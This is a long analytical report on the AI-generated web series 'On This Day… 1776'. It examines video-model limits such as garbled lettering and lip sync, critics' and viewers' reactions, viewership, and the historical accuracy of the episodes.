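### Why "America" came out wrong

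Google had acknowledged this weakness before the series began, in a technical report that describes Veo 3 as "still poor at generating text". The team may have used a newer version or another company's model, but the problem was common to the whole field. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image and video generation, calls text the weakest dimension for nearly all the models it covers. It points out that most of a picture can be approximate, whereas one wrong letter spoils a word.

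The training loss doesn't reflect this difference. The word "America" on a pamphlet might be 70 pixels wide and 15 high, about a tenth of one percent of a 1,280-by-720 frame, so even a completely wrong word barely changes the total error. A model can therefore do very well in training by learning that printed paper generally has dark upright strokes in even rows, without learning to spell. "Aamerledd" fits this explanation. It has the right opening letters in nearly the right order, is about the right length, and would look like English in a picture too small to read.

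Compression also makes small lettering harder to generate. If each block of the compressed video covers eight by eight pixels, a letter 15 pixels high is about two blocks tall, and the decoder has to rebuild all the letter's strokes from those blocks.

Small error rates per letter also compound over a word. The survey reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can make images, scored between 60.69% and 82.88% in tests of individual characters. A model that got each letter right 83% of the time, independently of the others, would spell the seven letters of "America" correctly about 27% of the time. At 61% per letter, that falls to about 3%. Letters in a common word are not independent, so a real model should do better with "America" than with an unusual surname.

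Johnston writes that the pamphlet "morphs" the word, which may mean that the spelling was correct at first and then changed. That would fit image-to-video generation. An image model or a person could have supplied a starting picture with the right spelling, and the video model could have lost the spelling once the paper moved. *TextVBench* (2026), a test for video models, treats producing the right text and preserving it over time as separate problems.

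The model caused the misspelling, but an artist looks at every take and an editor looks at every shot, so several people missed it or decided that it didn't matter. Visual effects artists have been adding signs and newspapers to films for decades, and copies of "Common Sense" survive, so the team could have laid a photograph of a real title page over the generated one.

### Short shots and the king's paper

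Companies limited the length of clips because attention requires so much computation, and the team would have kept shots short anyway because of the risk of errors. Neither reason fully accounts for what critics saw. Shots in modern Hollywood films also last only a few seconds on average, so an eight-second limit would not make an episode look unusual. The New Republic's critic describes cuts from tightening ropes to shouting mouths to hands on old books, and these shots are much shorter than any technical limit required.

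Some of the cuts may have come from the model. Google reports that Veo 3 tends towards cinematic footage "with frequent camera cuts and dramatic camera angles", so an artist who asked for one shot could get two. The editors also seem to have liked the style, as each important character gets a deliberate freeze-frame introduction, which the New Republic compares to "Kill Bill".

The cuts are also more noticeable because separately generated shots rarely match exactly. The New Republic found few establishing shots, the wide views that show viewers where everyone is. Every shot after a wide view would have to match its layout.

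The error in the snatched paper probably comes from its movement. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) lists consistency in scenes with complex motion as a known limitation. The sheet bends as it changes hands, and fingers cover part of it. Slow movement is easier to generate because neighbouring frames are nearly the same. The New Republic's critic found that heads moved naturally only in slow motion or extreme close-up. The series uses both heavily, possibly to hide this weakness.

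The A.V. Club's remark that AI can manage only two kinds of camera movement was too harsh even in January. The same studio had already made the journey through a human body in "Ancestra", though with DeepMind's help.

### Video models in late 2026

The first two episodes could only use models that existed before 29 January 2026. Several companies have released better ones since. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, makes the Seedance models, and Google has added the Gemini Omni family, which both generates and edits video. The table gives the longest clip each model can make in one pass. The last column shows how much attention computation that clip would need relative to Veo 3's eight-second clip, which is set to 1, if every model compared all pieces at the same picture size.

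| Model | Release | Longest clip | Attention work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | May 2025 | 8 seconds | 1 |
| Seedance 2.5 | July 2026 | 30 seconds | 14 |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | August 2026 | 10 seconds | 1.6 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | November 2026 | 15 seconds | 3.5 |

The companies have evidently found savings, since Google's announcement, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026), gives a 30% lower price alongside the longer clips. Thirty seconds is long enough for almost any shot the series might need, so clip length is no longer a good excuse for rapid cutting.

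Models have also become better at joining shots. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that Seedance 2.0 generates several shots, with the cuts between them, in a single pass. This helps keep characters and scenes consistent, probably because attention can link frames across the cuts. *Multi-Grid Post-Training for Long-Form Multi-Shot Video Generation* (2026) describes a related approach in MovieGrid, a research system that arranges successive parts of a film in a grid, like comic panels that all play at once, and generates them together.

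ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) announces that Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references. An artist could show the model Washington's face from every side, along with his uniform and the hill. According to gen-ai.news' *Google AI Releases Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash* (2026), version 1.1 of Google's model uses up to 10 seconds of earlier footage to continue a clip, while the previous version used only the last frame. A single frame can't show which way a man is walking or how fast.

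Version 1.1 also lets users set the first and last frames of a clip. An artist could use this for the king's paper, starting with the sheet in the aide's hand and ending with it in the king's. The model would still have to generate the movement in between correctly, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (May 2026) lists complex motion as a remaining challenge.

Faces should be steadier as well. Google promises "less visual drift or morphing" in version 1.2, according to Oberoi's *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). ByteDance trained a 4K version of Seedance 2.5 with more emphasis on fine facial cues and subtle movement, and gave about 20 studios and directors access to it in October, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026). Most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products.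 *GroundShot* (2026), a more cautious research paper from June, still treats consistency across shots as an open problem.

Independent rankings of video models are of limited help in explaining these errors. On arena.ai, viewers vote for the video they like better overall, so a model can rise in the ranking even if a particular fault remains. Seedance 2.0 had 1,460 points there for making video from text, and its closest rival, Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0, had 1,444. Under the usual formula for such scores, a 16-point lead means that viewers would prefer Seedance about 52% of the time.

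Lip sync has improved most clearly for voices that the model generates itself. Oberoi reports that version 1.2 is meant to produce more natural dialogue with proper lip sync. A production with human actors has to fit mouth movements to an existing recording instead. Seedance 2.5 may be able to do this, since it accepts audio as a reference. Gemini Omni Flash can change people's speech when editing video, but in May Google DeepMind was restricting that feature while it worked out how to offer it safely.

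ByteDance reportedly plans to release a newer model, Seedance 3.0, in late December (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December*, 2026).

Lettering has improved least. The May model card for Gemini Omni Flash lists producing perfectly accurate text as a limitation, and Oberoi doesn't list spelling among the improvements in version 1.2. *VTR-Bench* (October 2026), a test of text in generated video, records 602 cases of misspelled text and 480 of garbled text. These totals don't give the error rate of any one model, but the examples come from recent systems. Kling 3.0 and Vidu Q3 filled the prominent text on screens with invented words. HappyHorse 1.1 mixed recognisable fragments with malformed words, an error similar to "Aamerledd".

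## How did critics and viewers respond, and how did the series change during 2026?

The reaction was quick and almost entirely hostile. Within eight days of the launch, The A.V. Club, CNET, The Guardian and The Hollywood Reporter had all attacked the series, so the best-known reviews cover only two episodes or just the trailer. Few critics reviewed the later episodes. By the summer the makers had changed the titles, the pace and, at least once, the whole visual style.

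### Complaints about the pictures

The Guardian's *Requiem for a Film-Maker* (2026) is mostly about the characters' faces. Stuart Heritage noticed that their wrinkles kept changing colour and depth, as if the characters had been drawn on misaligned sheets of tissue paper. He also noted that the series often shows characters from behind, and joked that this spared viewers the faces. The series may use these shots to avoid faces, since they don't require lip sync.

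The A.V. Club compared the series' Benjamin Franklin to a character in "Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within", a 2001 computer-animated film with stiff, nearly human figures. Its critic and Heritage both thought Franklin looked like Anthony Hopkins. The A.V. Club's critic also thought the series would have looked much better with a couple of hired actors.

CNET's *Darren Aronofsky, Your AI Slop Is Ruining American History* more fairly blames both the AI and the people using it, criticizing "machine-driven AI slop and bad human choices". People chose every take in the series, so they are partly responsible for the bad shots.

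Angie Han of The Hollywood Reporter argued that the clips would barely pass as illustrations for a high-school history lesson and that the trouble with AI in filmmaking goes deeper than its technical limits, according to Landymore's *The Reviews are in on Darren Aronofsky's AI-Generated Show*. Landymore compared the series to an advertisement that doesn't end when it should.

Heritage did praise the human voices, calling them the most convincing part, especially in voiceover, when no mouths are moving. He also thought the characters were far better than Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" that caused an uproar in 2025, and he expected perfect-looking AI characters soon. If he is right, his main objection will no longer apply, because it depends on the faces looking wrong.

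### The New Republic's case

The New Republic's critic wrote that the complaint would be thin if the series' main fault were that it looked like garbage. He wanted an objection that would still apply if the images improved.

The critic begins with "John Adams", a 2008 HBO miniseries that he loves partly because it is disgusting. Its director, Tom Hooper, fills the frame with rotting teeth, sweaty wigs and bloody streets. A sailor has his leg amputated, a young woman undergoes a mastectomy, and George Washington loses a tooth at dinner. For the critic, these details show how easily the founders could have died of an infection or a cold winter, and he finds it moving that such fragile people built a country.

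He calls "On This Day… 1776" disembodied by comparison, closer to a hallucination than to history. Aronofsky's involvement surprised him, because he remembers nearly every Aronofsky film by the physical sensation it gave him.

He also says the series lacks imagination, since he can't tell what AI let the filmmakers do that they couldn't have done before. He quotes the technology entrepreneur Anil Dash, who argued that AI removes the drudgery from programming and leaves the creative part, but does the opposite in every other creative field. The critic suspects that getting the technology to work took priority over every creative decision. The episodes move so fast that nearly every line has to explain the plot. When one slows down for a conversation, such as Franklin's first meeting with Thomas Paine, it resembles the filmed interludes in a video game.

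His last argument is about the audience. In 1915 the director D. W. Griffith predicted that within ten years schoolchildren would learn practically everything from moving pictures, and would never have to read history again because they could press a button and watch it happen. The critic thinks today's AI optimists share that wish and treat reading and research as obstacles. He considers whether a student cramming for a test, a film student or an ordinary viewer would enjoy the series, and decides that none of them would. He concludes that the makers may want to create a new kind of viewer, who knows less, expects less and wouldn't notice that anything was missing.

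The argument about bodies is the best of these because it is based on the series' own aim. Primordial Soup set out to show the Revolution as "a fragile experiment", and characters with rubber skin don't seem fragile. But the critic blames the technology for something the scripts could have improved, for example by giving Washington a toothache or putting smallpox in the camp outside Boston. Hand-drawn characters have made audiences wince and cry for decades without real bodies. The comparison with "John Adams" is also uneven, since that series ran for more than eight hours and each of these episodes lasts four or five minutes.

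The charge about imagination was fair when he made it, because he had seen only the early episodes, and a crew with enough money could have filmed nearly everything in them. The Nightly made a similar point, suggesting that AI's only new contribution was making the series "on the cheap". The anonymous production source came close to agreeing in the Ars Technica interview, Orland's *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea* (2026), saying that the team could never have achieved the same thing for the money. But the source also promised that future episodes would show "things that cameras just can't even do", and some of the summer episodes tried to.

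The argument about the audience has the least support. Neither Primordial Soup nor Time proposed that videos should replace books, and a series can lower the public's expectations only if the public watches it. The critic's worry makes more sense as a prediction about AI video in general.

He also dated the first episode's release four weeks too early and wrote that Time commissioned the series, which neither company has said, but these slips don't weaken his argument.

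### The charge of betrayal

Some people would have objected to the series however good it looked. The television writer and producer Steven S. DeKnight called it a "complete betrayal of cinema" (Ruimy, 2026, *Darren Aronofsky's AI Series '1776' Draws Severe Backlash*). PC Gamer wrote that Aronofsky might have "finally killed art".

Fans were just as angry. Daily Dot collected posts from the first two days, including one from someone who had defended Aronofsky for much of 2025 and several from people who had given up on him. One poster wanted the film industry to expel him and the actors' union to expel everyone who had voiced a character. Much of this anger was about jobs, so a better-looking series would not have calmed it and might have made it worse.

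The charge depends on Aronofsky's reputation, and critics often assumed he had made the creative decisions himself. The New Republic's critic attributed the editing style to him, and Heritage called the series the most disturbing thing he had made. But Aronofsky is the executive producer, and nobody has said publicly how closely he supervised the shots.

Kotaku treated the series as a test of whether a great director could make AI serve his purposes, and declared that it had failed. If other people directed the episodes, the series wasn't quite that test. Kotaku also described Aronofsky as teaming up with Primordial Soup, but he founded the company. That is a better reason to hold him responsible than the directing, since as founder he could presumably have stopped the release.

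Filmmakers also disagree about AI, and DeKnight spoke for one side. Ruimy lists Michael Mann, Paul Schrader, Werner Herzog, James Cameron and the cinematographer Roger Deakins among recent supporters of its use in film, but Guillermo del Toro has argued that high-end cinema should avoid it entirely, according to eWEEK.

### The defence

Ben Bitonti of Time Studios defended the series in the launch announcement, before any criticism had appeared. He called it a glimpse of "thoughtful, creative, artist-led use of AI" that would expand craft instead of replacing it. "Artist-led" is accurate in one sense, because people planned the shots and picked the takes, but the description is less persuasive because the studio didn't name any of the artists.

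The production source made a more modest case to Orland. "It's a huge experiment, really", the source said, adding that the team expected to make mistakes, see how audiences reacted and improve as the tools did. When Orland asked why the producers believed AI was ready to replace on-screen actors, the source replied that they didn't know it was, only that the technology was good enough to try.

This is a reasonable way to learn a new tool, but Time had presented the series differently. In its introduction, Time promised a world that "feels vibrant, richly textured, and immediate" and ended by calling the series "the cure for what ails us". Viewers who clicked through from that introduction expected a finished programme and judged the series as one.

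Orland also defended the writers, arguing that Heritage's remark about "ChatGPT-sounding sloganeering" was misplaced because people wrote the scripts. But Heritage was mocking the phrase "rebellion becomes resolve", which he quoted from the video's YouTube description, not the dialogue. The studio has not said who wrote the descriptions, so Heritage may have been right.

A few AI enthusiasts liked the series. Nick St. Pierre wrote that there was an enormous gap between the AI videos people usually see on X and what "a true storyteller" like Aronofsky could make with the same tools. The account el.cine praised Aronofsky for doing what most Hollywood directors are "too scared to do". The same post said, without giving a source, that the series was made with Veo and Nano Banana, Google's image generator. Neither post highly praised the episodes themselves. St. Pierre compared them with ordinary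 AI clips, while most critics compared them with films and television. eWEEK quotes a YouTube commenter who told people to watch Ken Burns's recent documentary about the Revolution, which the series was unlikely to match.

Aronofsky seems not to have responded publicly to the criticism. The Nightly reported, when two episodes were out, that he had yet to address the backlash directly, and no later public reply has turned up. Articles about the series tend to quote things he said before it existed. The Mary Sue used an August 2025 interview in which he said that artists who fought AI were not making sense to him and argued, "If we don't shape these tools, somebody else will." That is a reason to experiment with AI, but it doesn't answer the objections of people who watched the series and disliked it.

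### Would people have liked it more without the AI label?

Every reviewer of the series knew that AI had made the pictures. Psychologists have tested how much such knowledge affects people's judgment by showing them the same work with different labels.

The largest such study, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, covers 16 experiments with about 27,000 participants. The researchers had people read and rate a piece of creative writing, and varied what they said about its author. Ratings fell by about 6% on average when people believed that AI had been involved, equivalent to a drop from 7 out of 10 to about 6.6.

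*Humans versus AI*, a 2023 study by Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues, showed participants pictures that were all made by AI, with some randomly labeled as made by a person. Participants liked the pictures with the human label more and rated them higher for beauty, depth and worth. In a second experiment, the label's effect on ratings of depth and worth depended on a participant's attitude to AI.

That last result fits the reception of "On This Day… 1776" well. People who already disliked AI called the series a betrayal, while St. Pierre and el.cine were impressed. The label could also explain why some people condemned it after seeing only a trailer or a screenshot.

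But a penalty of 6% is far too small to make people ridicule a good series. It is also an average across people recruited to read and rate something, whereas many of the YouTube commenters had probably come because they had heard the series was awful. More importantly, these experiments change only the label on a work, so they don't measure how people react to visible faults, such as the king's lips moving out of time with his voice. Such an experiment would be difficult to run on the series itself, because most viewers would recognise the AI within seconds.

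Angel Studios' film "Young Washington", a biography of George Washington released in July 2026, offers a rough comparison. Its makers used a lot of AI effects, but Pearl notes that these attracted little attention, that critics found the film mostly fine, if generic, and that it was a modest hit. So the audience tolerated AI in a story about Washington when they didn't notice it. But the two productions differ in too many other ways to show how much the AI label matters. "Young Washington", for example, had real actors on screen.

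### How many people watched?

The series drew a small audience for something so widely discussed. Defector reported that the most viewed item was the 40-second trailer, with fewer than 250,000 views. Time's YouTube channel had 1.52 million subscribers in early February, according to Drop Media's *Time Studios and Darren Aronofsky use AI to tell the story* (2026), so even the trailer had fewer than one view for every six subscribers. Some of those views must have come from people who followed a link in a hostile article.

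Defector's review is undated but was online by 24 July 2026. It opens with a picture of threads from the American flag twisting into civil rights marchers. The picture probably comes from the ninth episode, about Betsy Ross and the flag, which would date the review and its view count to between 17 June and 24 July.

Gondola, a site that tracks posts on social media, has recorded figures for three of the later episodes:

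| Episode | Posted | Views | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, Betsy Ross | 17 June | 2,233 | 66 | 16 |
| 10, Thomas Jefferson | 30 June | 1,522 | 36 | 29 |
| 14, Thomas Hickey | 7 August | 986 | 25 | 8 |

Gondola doesn't say when it took these counts. If it took them within a day or so of each upload, the final totals could be several times higher, and the apparent decline between episodes might only mean that it checked some videos sooner than others. Even so, one or two thousand views is very low for a channel of this size. The counts suggest that by the summer most subscribers were ignoring the series, including the people who had enjoyed hating it in January.

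The tenth episode drew 19 comments per thousand views, compared with seven or eight for the other two, probably because it was the strangest of the three. These figures don't show whether viewers liked it.

nss magazine wrote that users had given the series the lowest scores on major review platforms, but it didn't name the platforms or give any figures.

### The series after March

Orland's source admitted in February that the team was "pushing deadlines" more often than not, and the gaps between episodes grew longer in the spring. These averages come from the release dates on TheTVDB and Time's YouTube channel:

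| Period | New episodes | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January to 17 March | 3 | 16 days |
| 17 March to 17 June | 4 | 23 days |
| 17 June to 7 August | 5 | 10 days |

The team sped up considerably in the summer, but by 7 August, when Time posted the fourteenth episode, it had still released only about half as many as a weekly schedule required. No later episodes have turned up in listings or the press. The makers have not announced an end to the series. They may have stopped early or continued without outside attention.

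The release dates also stopped matching the anniversaries of the events depicted. The fourteenth episode is about Thomas Hickey, a member of Washington's guard who secretly worked for the British. The army hanged him on 28 June 1776, and the episode missed the anniversary by 40 days.

By then the episode titles no longer included dates. The first five all did, so the change probably began with the sixth. Defector's critic quoted three of the new titles, including "Britain's Plan to END America in One Campaign" and "John Adams Had To Turn Drunk Arguments Into a Revolution", and dismissed them as a poor attempt to attract search traffic. They probably were, but the old titles had disadvantages. Few people would search for "March 5: Massacre Day", and a date in the title made it obvious that the episode was late.

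Time also changed its descriptions of the series. From at least the ninth episode, it kept the phrase "one day at a time" but described the series as re-examining "the most famous artifacts and moments in American history", which no longer commits the makers to covering any particular day.

The series changed most with its tenth episode, which Time posted on 30 June. The episode shows Thomas Jefferson trying to write the Declaration of Independence. In a scene styled like Japanese anime, he has to fight King George III, who is bare-chested and wearing his crown. The ghost of the philosopher John Locke stands in Jefferson's corner, and each punch represents an idea. This is the closest known release to 4 July. Episodes 11 to 13 appeared in the following five weeks, and one of them may have come out on 4 July, but no record of their dates has turned up.

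Anime suits a video model much better than the earlier style did. Defector's critic had complained that AI filmmakers insist on photorealism because they want to fool sceptics, and Heritage thought the series had aimed for photorealism and missed. A drawn face doesn't need realistic skin, and anime audiences are used to simple mouth movements that only loosely match the words. The fight also partly answers The New Republic's complaint about imagination, since no camera could have filmed it. But an ordinary animation studio could have drawn it, as well as the flag that turns into marchers, which Defector's critic found as repulsive as a horror film.

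The source had said that the team would watch how audiences reacted, so the new titles and style may have been responses to the bad reviews, though the makers have not confirmed this. They may also simply have wanted to attract clicks.

The new style didn't win over the remaining critics. In late July, Pearl embedded the anime episode at the end of an article to show how bad the studio's work could be. He found many of the other videos even less appealing, particularly those featuring Benjamin Franklin. Defector's review was equally harsh, but its most specific complaint, about the king's lips, concerns the first episode.

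There is no good evidence that the episodes got better, as the source had promised they would. The team could have switched to better video models during the year, but no critic has compared the faces or lip sync in an August episode with those in a January one, and no favourable review of any later episode has turned up.

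## Is the history accurate, and can invented footage mislead viewers?

Most reviewers criticized the images, not the history. Primordial Soup called the series "grounded in historical records" in its launch announcement, and the early episodes are, in outline. The events happened, and some of Washington's dialogue comes from his own papers. But the published summaries are wrong or overconfident about how events were connected, both in why Washington raised a flag and in who persuaded Thomas Paine to write "Common Sense". The date in the third episode's title also doesn't match the records of Henry Knox's journey.

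### Which flag flew on Prospect Hill, and why?

In TheTVDB's summary of "The Flag," Washington raises a new flag "in response to" King George III's declaration of rebellion. But on 4 January 1776, Washington wrote to his former secretary, Joseph Reed, that the army had hoisted the flag "in compliment to the United Colonies" on the day the new Continental Army came into being, before the king's words reached him. *Our advices conclude with the following anecdote* (2024), a post on historian J. L. Bell's blog Boston 1775, reprints the letter beside a newspaper report that borrowed from it.

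The king's words come from his speech to Parliament in October 1775. *The Flag on Prospect Hill* (Ansoff, 2006) reports that copies reached Boston at the end of December, and the British sent a batch over to the American lines at about New Year. Washington found it farcical that the British saw the flag and took it as a sign of surrender, assuming that the speech had frightened the rebels. Four accounts survive from that month.

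| Account | Date in January 1776 | Name for the flag | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | 4 | "the Union Flag" | Flag, then speech |
| Pennsylvania Packet, a newspaper | 15 | "the great Union Flag" | Speech at Roxbury, flag, then speech at Cambridge |
| A British ship's captain in Boston | 17 | "the Union Flag" | Speech, then flag |
| Lieutenant William Carter, British army | 26 | "a union flag (above the continental with the thirteen stripes)" | Speech, then flag |

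The two British witnesses agree with the episode, but they were guessing at the motives of an army they could see only from a distance, while Washington commanded it. The newspaper's version may explain the disagreement. Roxbury was at the southern end of the siege lines and Washington's headquarters were in Cambridge, so someone in the American army could have had the speech before the flag went up without Washington having read it.

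The day is a little uncertain. According to Boston 1775's *The Great Union Flag and the Boston Gentry* (2008), the copies went out on 1 January and the flag went up the next morning. A defender of the episode could also cite the king's formal proclamation of rebellion, which he issued in August and the Americans had read long before New Year, but Washington gave a different reason.

Historians also disagree about the flag. The launch announcement names the Grand Union Flag, which has thirteen red and white stripes and the British crosses in one corner. Ansoff argues that the army raised an ordinary British Union Flag with no stripes. All three eyewitnesses wrote "union flag", and none of them described a single flag with both crosses and stripes. Washington's joke also makes sense only if the British would recognise the flag as their own. The striped flag was a new design for the navy in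 Philadelphia, and it doesn't appear in Washington's letters to Congress from the second half of 1775. Ansoff traces the idea that it flew on Prospect Hill to a footnote in an 1849 history of the siege.

A rebel camp could plausibly have flown a British flag. Colonists had flown it for years to protest against Parliament while professing loyalty to the king, and in 1774 the people of Taunton, Massachusetts, put one on a pole with the words "Liberty and Union".

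*Revisiting the Flag at Prospect Hill* (DeLear, 2014) defends the traditional account. The striped flag had flown on the warship Alfred in Philadelphia on 3 December 1775, less than a month before the Prospect Hill flag-raising, and other writers of the time called it a "union flag" too. On 10 January, a British spy described it as the British Union with thirteen stripes and said the colonists called it the American flag. DeLear also thinks it unlikely that an army at open war with Britain would mark its inauguration by raising the British flag.

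DeLear shows that "union flag" could mean the striped Grand Union. But people who used the phrase that way tended to mention the stripes, and Washington didn't. Carter did mention them, though he seems to describe two flags on one pole, in which case both historians are partly right. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, so the episode wasn't wrong to show the Grand Union. But a scene of soldiers flying the king's own flag while besieging his army would have conveyed the uncertainty of that winter better than a brand-new banner.

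### Who persuaded Paine to write "Common Sense"?

In the second episode, Paine arrives from England and Benjamin Franklin encourages him to write. Paine landed in Philadelphia at the end of November 1774, more than a year before the pamphlet came out. He carried a letter of introduction from Franklin, whom he had met in London, where Franklin was still living. Franklin didn't get home until May 1775, so he could not have welcomed Paine to America.

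Franklin did later encourage Paine to write. By Paine's account, Franklin offered him materials in October 1775 for a history of the dispute with Britain. Paine had already outlined "Common Sense" and nearly finished its first part, and he hoped to surprise Franklin with it.

Benjamin Rush, a Philadelphia doctor who later signed the Declaration of Independence, has the best claim to have suggested the pamphlet, but the episode summaries don't mention him. In a memoir quoted in Harvard's *Delegate Discussions*, Rush says that he had begun an address in favour of independence but feared the reaction. He told Paine that a newcomer could live anywhere, while Rush's own profession and connections tied him to Philadelphia, where many people opposed independence. Paine agreed to write the pamphlet, and he read each chapter aloud at Rush's house. Rush says he also found the printer and replaced Paine's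 title, "Plain Truth", with "Common Sense".

Rush was an old man who thought highly of his own part in events, and his accounts differ slightly. In his memoir, he says he advised Paine to show the finished text to Franklin, the astronomer David Rittenhouse and Samuel Adams. In an 1809 letter, reprinted in Boston 1775's *Paine "Immediately Began His Famous Pamphlet"* (2009), he names the lawyer James Wilson instead of Rittenhouse. But John Adams supported the story about the title, and in both accounts Franklin becomes involved only after Paine has written the text.

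It is doubtful that Franklin saw even the manuscript. *Benjamin Franklin's Role in the Writing of Common Sense* (Dodson, 2010) quotes two modern authors who say that he helped or suggested revisions. But the Paine scholar Alfred Owen Aldridge argued that Franklin was still guessing at the author's identity a month after publication. Dodson goes further and says Franklin wrote that he did not know who the author was. In the letter itself, which Harvard prints, Franklin calls Paine "the reputed, and I think the real Author". That could be a guess or discretion about an anonymous pamphlet. Joseph Hewes, a North Carolina delegate, reported that some people thought Franklin had a hand in the pamphlet and that Franklin denied it.

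The date in the episode title is off by only a day, since a newspaper advertised the pamphlet as published on 9 January. The same page carried the king's October speech, so readers in Philadelphia saw the king's threats and Paine's answer together. The writers could have used this to link the first two episodes.

Many people argued against independence, though TheTVDB's summary ends with it becoming "irrefutable". John Adams liked the arguments for independence in Paine's pamphlet but thought its plan of government so foolish that he published "Thoughts on Government" to counteract it. He later wrote that Paine's pamphlet had probably converted some people but had also provoked opponents who turned important supporters away from the cause.

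### When did Knox deliver the guns?

The third episode is called "January 26: The Guns of Ticonderoga", but no record of the journey gives that date special importance. In November 1775, Washington sent Knox to fetch the artillery. Knox reached Fort Ticonderoga on 5 December, and Saratoga 250's *Henry Knox's Holiday Stay in Saratoga* describes boats carrying the guns down Lake George, which had not yet frozen.

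Mass Moments, a Massachusetts history site, reprints two of Knox's letters to Washington. On 17 December Knox had 42 sleds ready and planned to travel through Kinderhook, Great Barrington and Springfield. He hoped to deliver a "noble train of artillery" within 16 or 17 days. By 5 January he had only reached Albany, because he had waited days for snow and then a "cruel thaw" had made it impossible to cross the Hudson. A lack of snow and cold therefore delayed him on much of the New York leg, although the summary's "snow and ice" suggests that winter weather was the obstacle.

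There is almost no record of the last stretch of Knox's journey. *Colonel Henry Knox* (2026), a local-history article, notes that Knox's journal ends on 13 January in western Massachusetts. Bronze plaques mark a route through more than a dozen towns east of Springfield, but neither Worcester's newspaper nor the diary of a well-informed minister who lived beside the supposed route mentioned the guns passing.

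General William Heath wrote that Knox came to camp on 18 January and that orders had been given to stop the guns at Framingham, some 20 miles west of Boston. Adams, in *Diary of John Adams, volume 2*, records seeing the guns there on 25 January and lists 58 pieces. The traditional date for their arrival in Cambridge is 24 January. Boston 1775's *When Henry Knox Came Back to Cambridge* (2017) traces that date to an 1873 biography that cites no source, and Bell apologises there for having repeated it himself. Dorsen, in *On the Trail of Henry Knox*, gives 27 January. The studio's date falls between these two doubtful dates, when the guns were very likely still in Framingham.

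### Errors and dramatic licence

All historical dramas compress events, and a five-minute episode has to compress a lot. The people who make them often defend this as serving a larger truth. Commonplace's *Accuracy versus "Truth" in Television* reports on a public event where academics and the makers of "Turn", a television series about spies in the Revolution, mainly discussed this issue. A fair test is whether a change leaves viewers with a false idea of what happened.

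Johnston found two changes to Washington's words that pass this test. In "The Flag", Washington tells his men that history may not furnish another case of an army holding its position near the enemy for six months while disbanding and recruiting a replacement. He actually wrote this to John Hancock, the president of Congress, on 4 January. Moving it into a speech does little harm, since the thought is his and dates from the same week. He also calls the men troops of the "United Colonies", in a line taken from orders he had issued the previous July. The captions say "United Provinces", as the orders did, so someone on the production had the original text and someone changed the spoken line.

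Squeezing Paine's first year in America into a few minutes is also normal. Giving Rush's part to Franklin is worse, because viewers will come away with a basic fact wrong. Similarly, TheTVDB's summary of the fifth episode puts Knox in charge of occupying Dorchester Heights, the hills that commanded Boston, but General John Thomas led that operation on the night of 4 March. Both changes credit someone the series has already introduced, which saves time but makes the Revolution look like the work of a few friends.

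The ninth episode is the least defensible. Time's caption describes it as "the untold story of Betsy Ross" and the series as "not the triumphant myth you were taught". But the story that Ross, a Philadelphia seamstress, made the first American flag for Washington is one of the most frequently told in American history. Her grandson made it public in 1870, and no document from 1776 supports it. Crotty (2010), on the US National Archives blog, shows a picture of the scene with the words "according to legend". PBS SoCal's *A New Flag for a New Country* says little is known about who made the first flag.

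A good historical adviser would have caught this. The launch announcement doesn't name an adviser, and none has turned up in other coverage. No published assessment of the series by an academic historian has turned up either. Johnston recommends Ken Burns's documentary "The American Revolution" instead, partly because historians contributed to it. Their involvement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. The American Scholar's *Patriot Acts* accuses Burns's second episode, which covers May 1775 to July 1776, of numerous errors and omissions.

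### A fragile experiment, and for whom?

The studio's main historical claim is that the Revolution was "a fragile experiment". eWEEK thought this emphasis on doubt and chance matched modern scholarship. It also matches what Washington wrote at the time. SMU's *New Year's with George Washington* quotes him as writing at the end of 1775 that the old year "closes with a melancholy prospect". He had 10,000 fewer soldiers than he needed for the siege. His line about disbanding one army while recruiting another makes the same point, so including it strengthened the episode's history even though the writers got the occasion wrong.

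The summaries, by contrast, make the outcome sound inevitable by describing a flag "unifying the identity" of the rebels and a pamphlet that settles the argument.

Defector's critic objected that the series shows "a parade of squinting white men" resisting tyranny while Indigenous, African and Indian people appear in the background like extras. The critic acknowledged that films about the Revolution have long done this, but found it odd in a format that supposedly has no author. The critic also thought the faces looked like those of modern actors, without the weathering of colonial life.

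The episodes could have avoided this by drawing on their own subjects. On 30 December 1775, two days before the flag-raising, Washington allowed his recruiters to enlist free Black men, whom earlier orders had kept out of the new army. That decision would have been excellent material for an episode about soldiers deciding whether they belong to one side. Rush wrote that he sought Paine out because he admired an essay against the slavery of Africans that he understood Paine had written. By omitting Rush, the summaries also omit slavery, the subject that brought the two men together.

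People wrote the scripts and so chose the subjects, but the model may have partly determined how the background figures look. If an artist prompts only for "colonial soldiers," the model will tend to generate figures like those in the pictures it was trained on. An artist who thinks of this can correct it in the prompt.

### Photographs of a time before photography

Orland describes the scenes as photorealistic, with avatars of Washington, Paine and Franklin. Photography dates from the 1820s, so no photographs of these events exist. Washington's appearance is known only from sources such as portraits and a mask that a sculptor made from his face.

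A filmed drama has the same problem, but viewers of "John Adams" know that Paul Giamatti is playing him, and they see Giamatti in other roles. The generated Washington isn't played by an actor they could recognize, so if the face were convincing enough, viewers could come to think that Washington looked like that. Franklin is a partial exception, since critics kept noticing his resemblance to Anthony Hopkins.

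Generated pictures also contain details that nobody researched. Johnston spotted what looked like modern door hinges and vinyl siding on a house that Washington walks out of. On a film set, someone has to find or build the door, and the props department can ask what hinges looked like in 1776. The model generates a complete door even if nobody has looked that up. A historian could approve the script and still miss the hinges, so someone who knows the period has to check every take. The Nightly said a human set designer or props person might have caught the misspelled pamphlet, on which "America" changed twice within two seconds.

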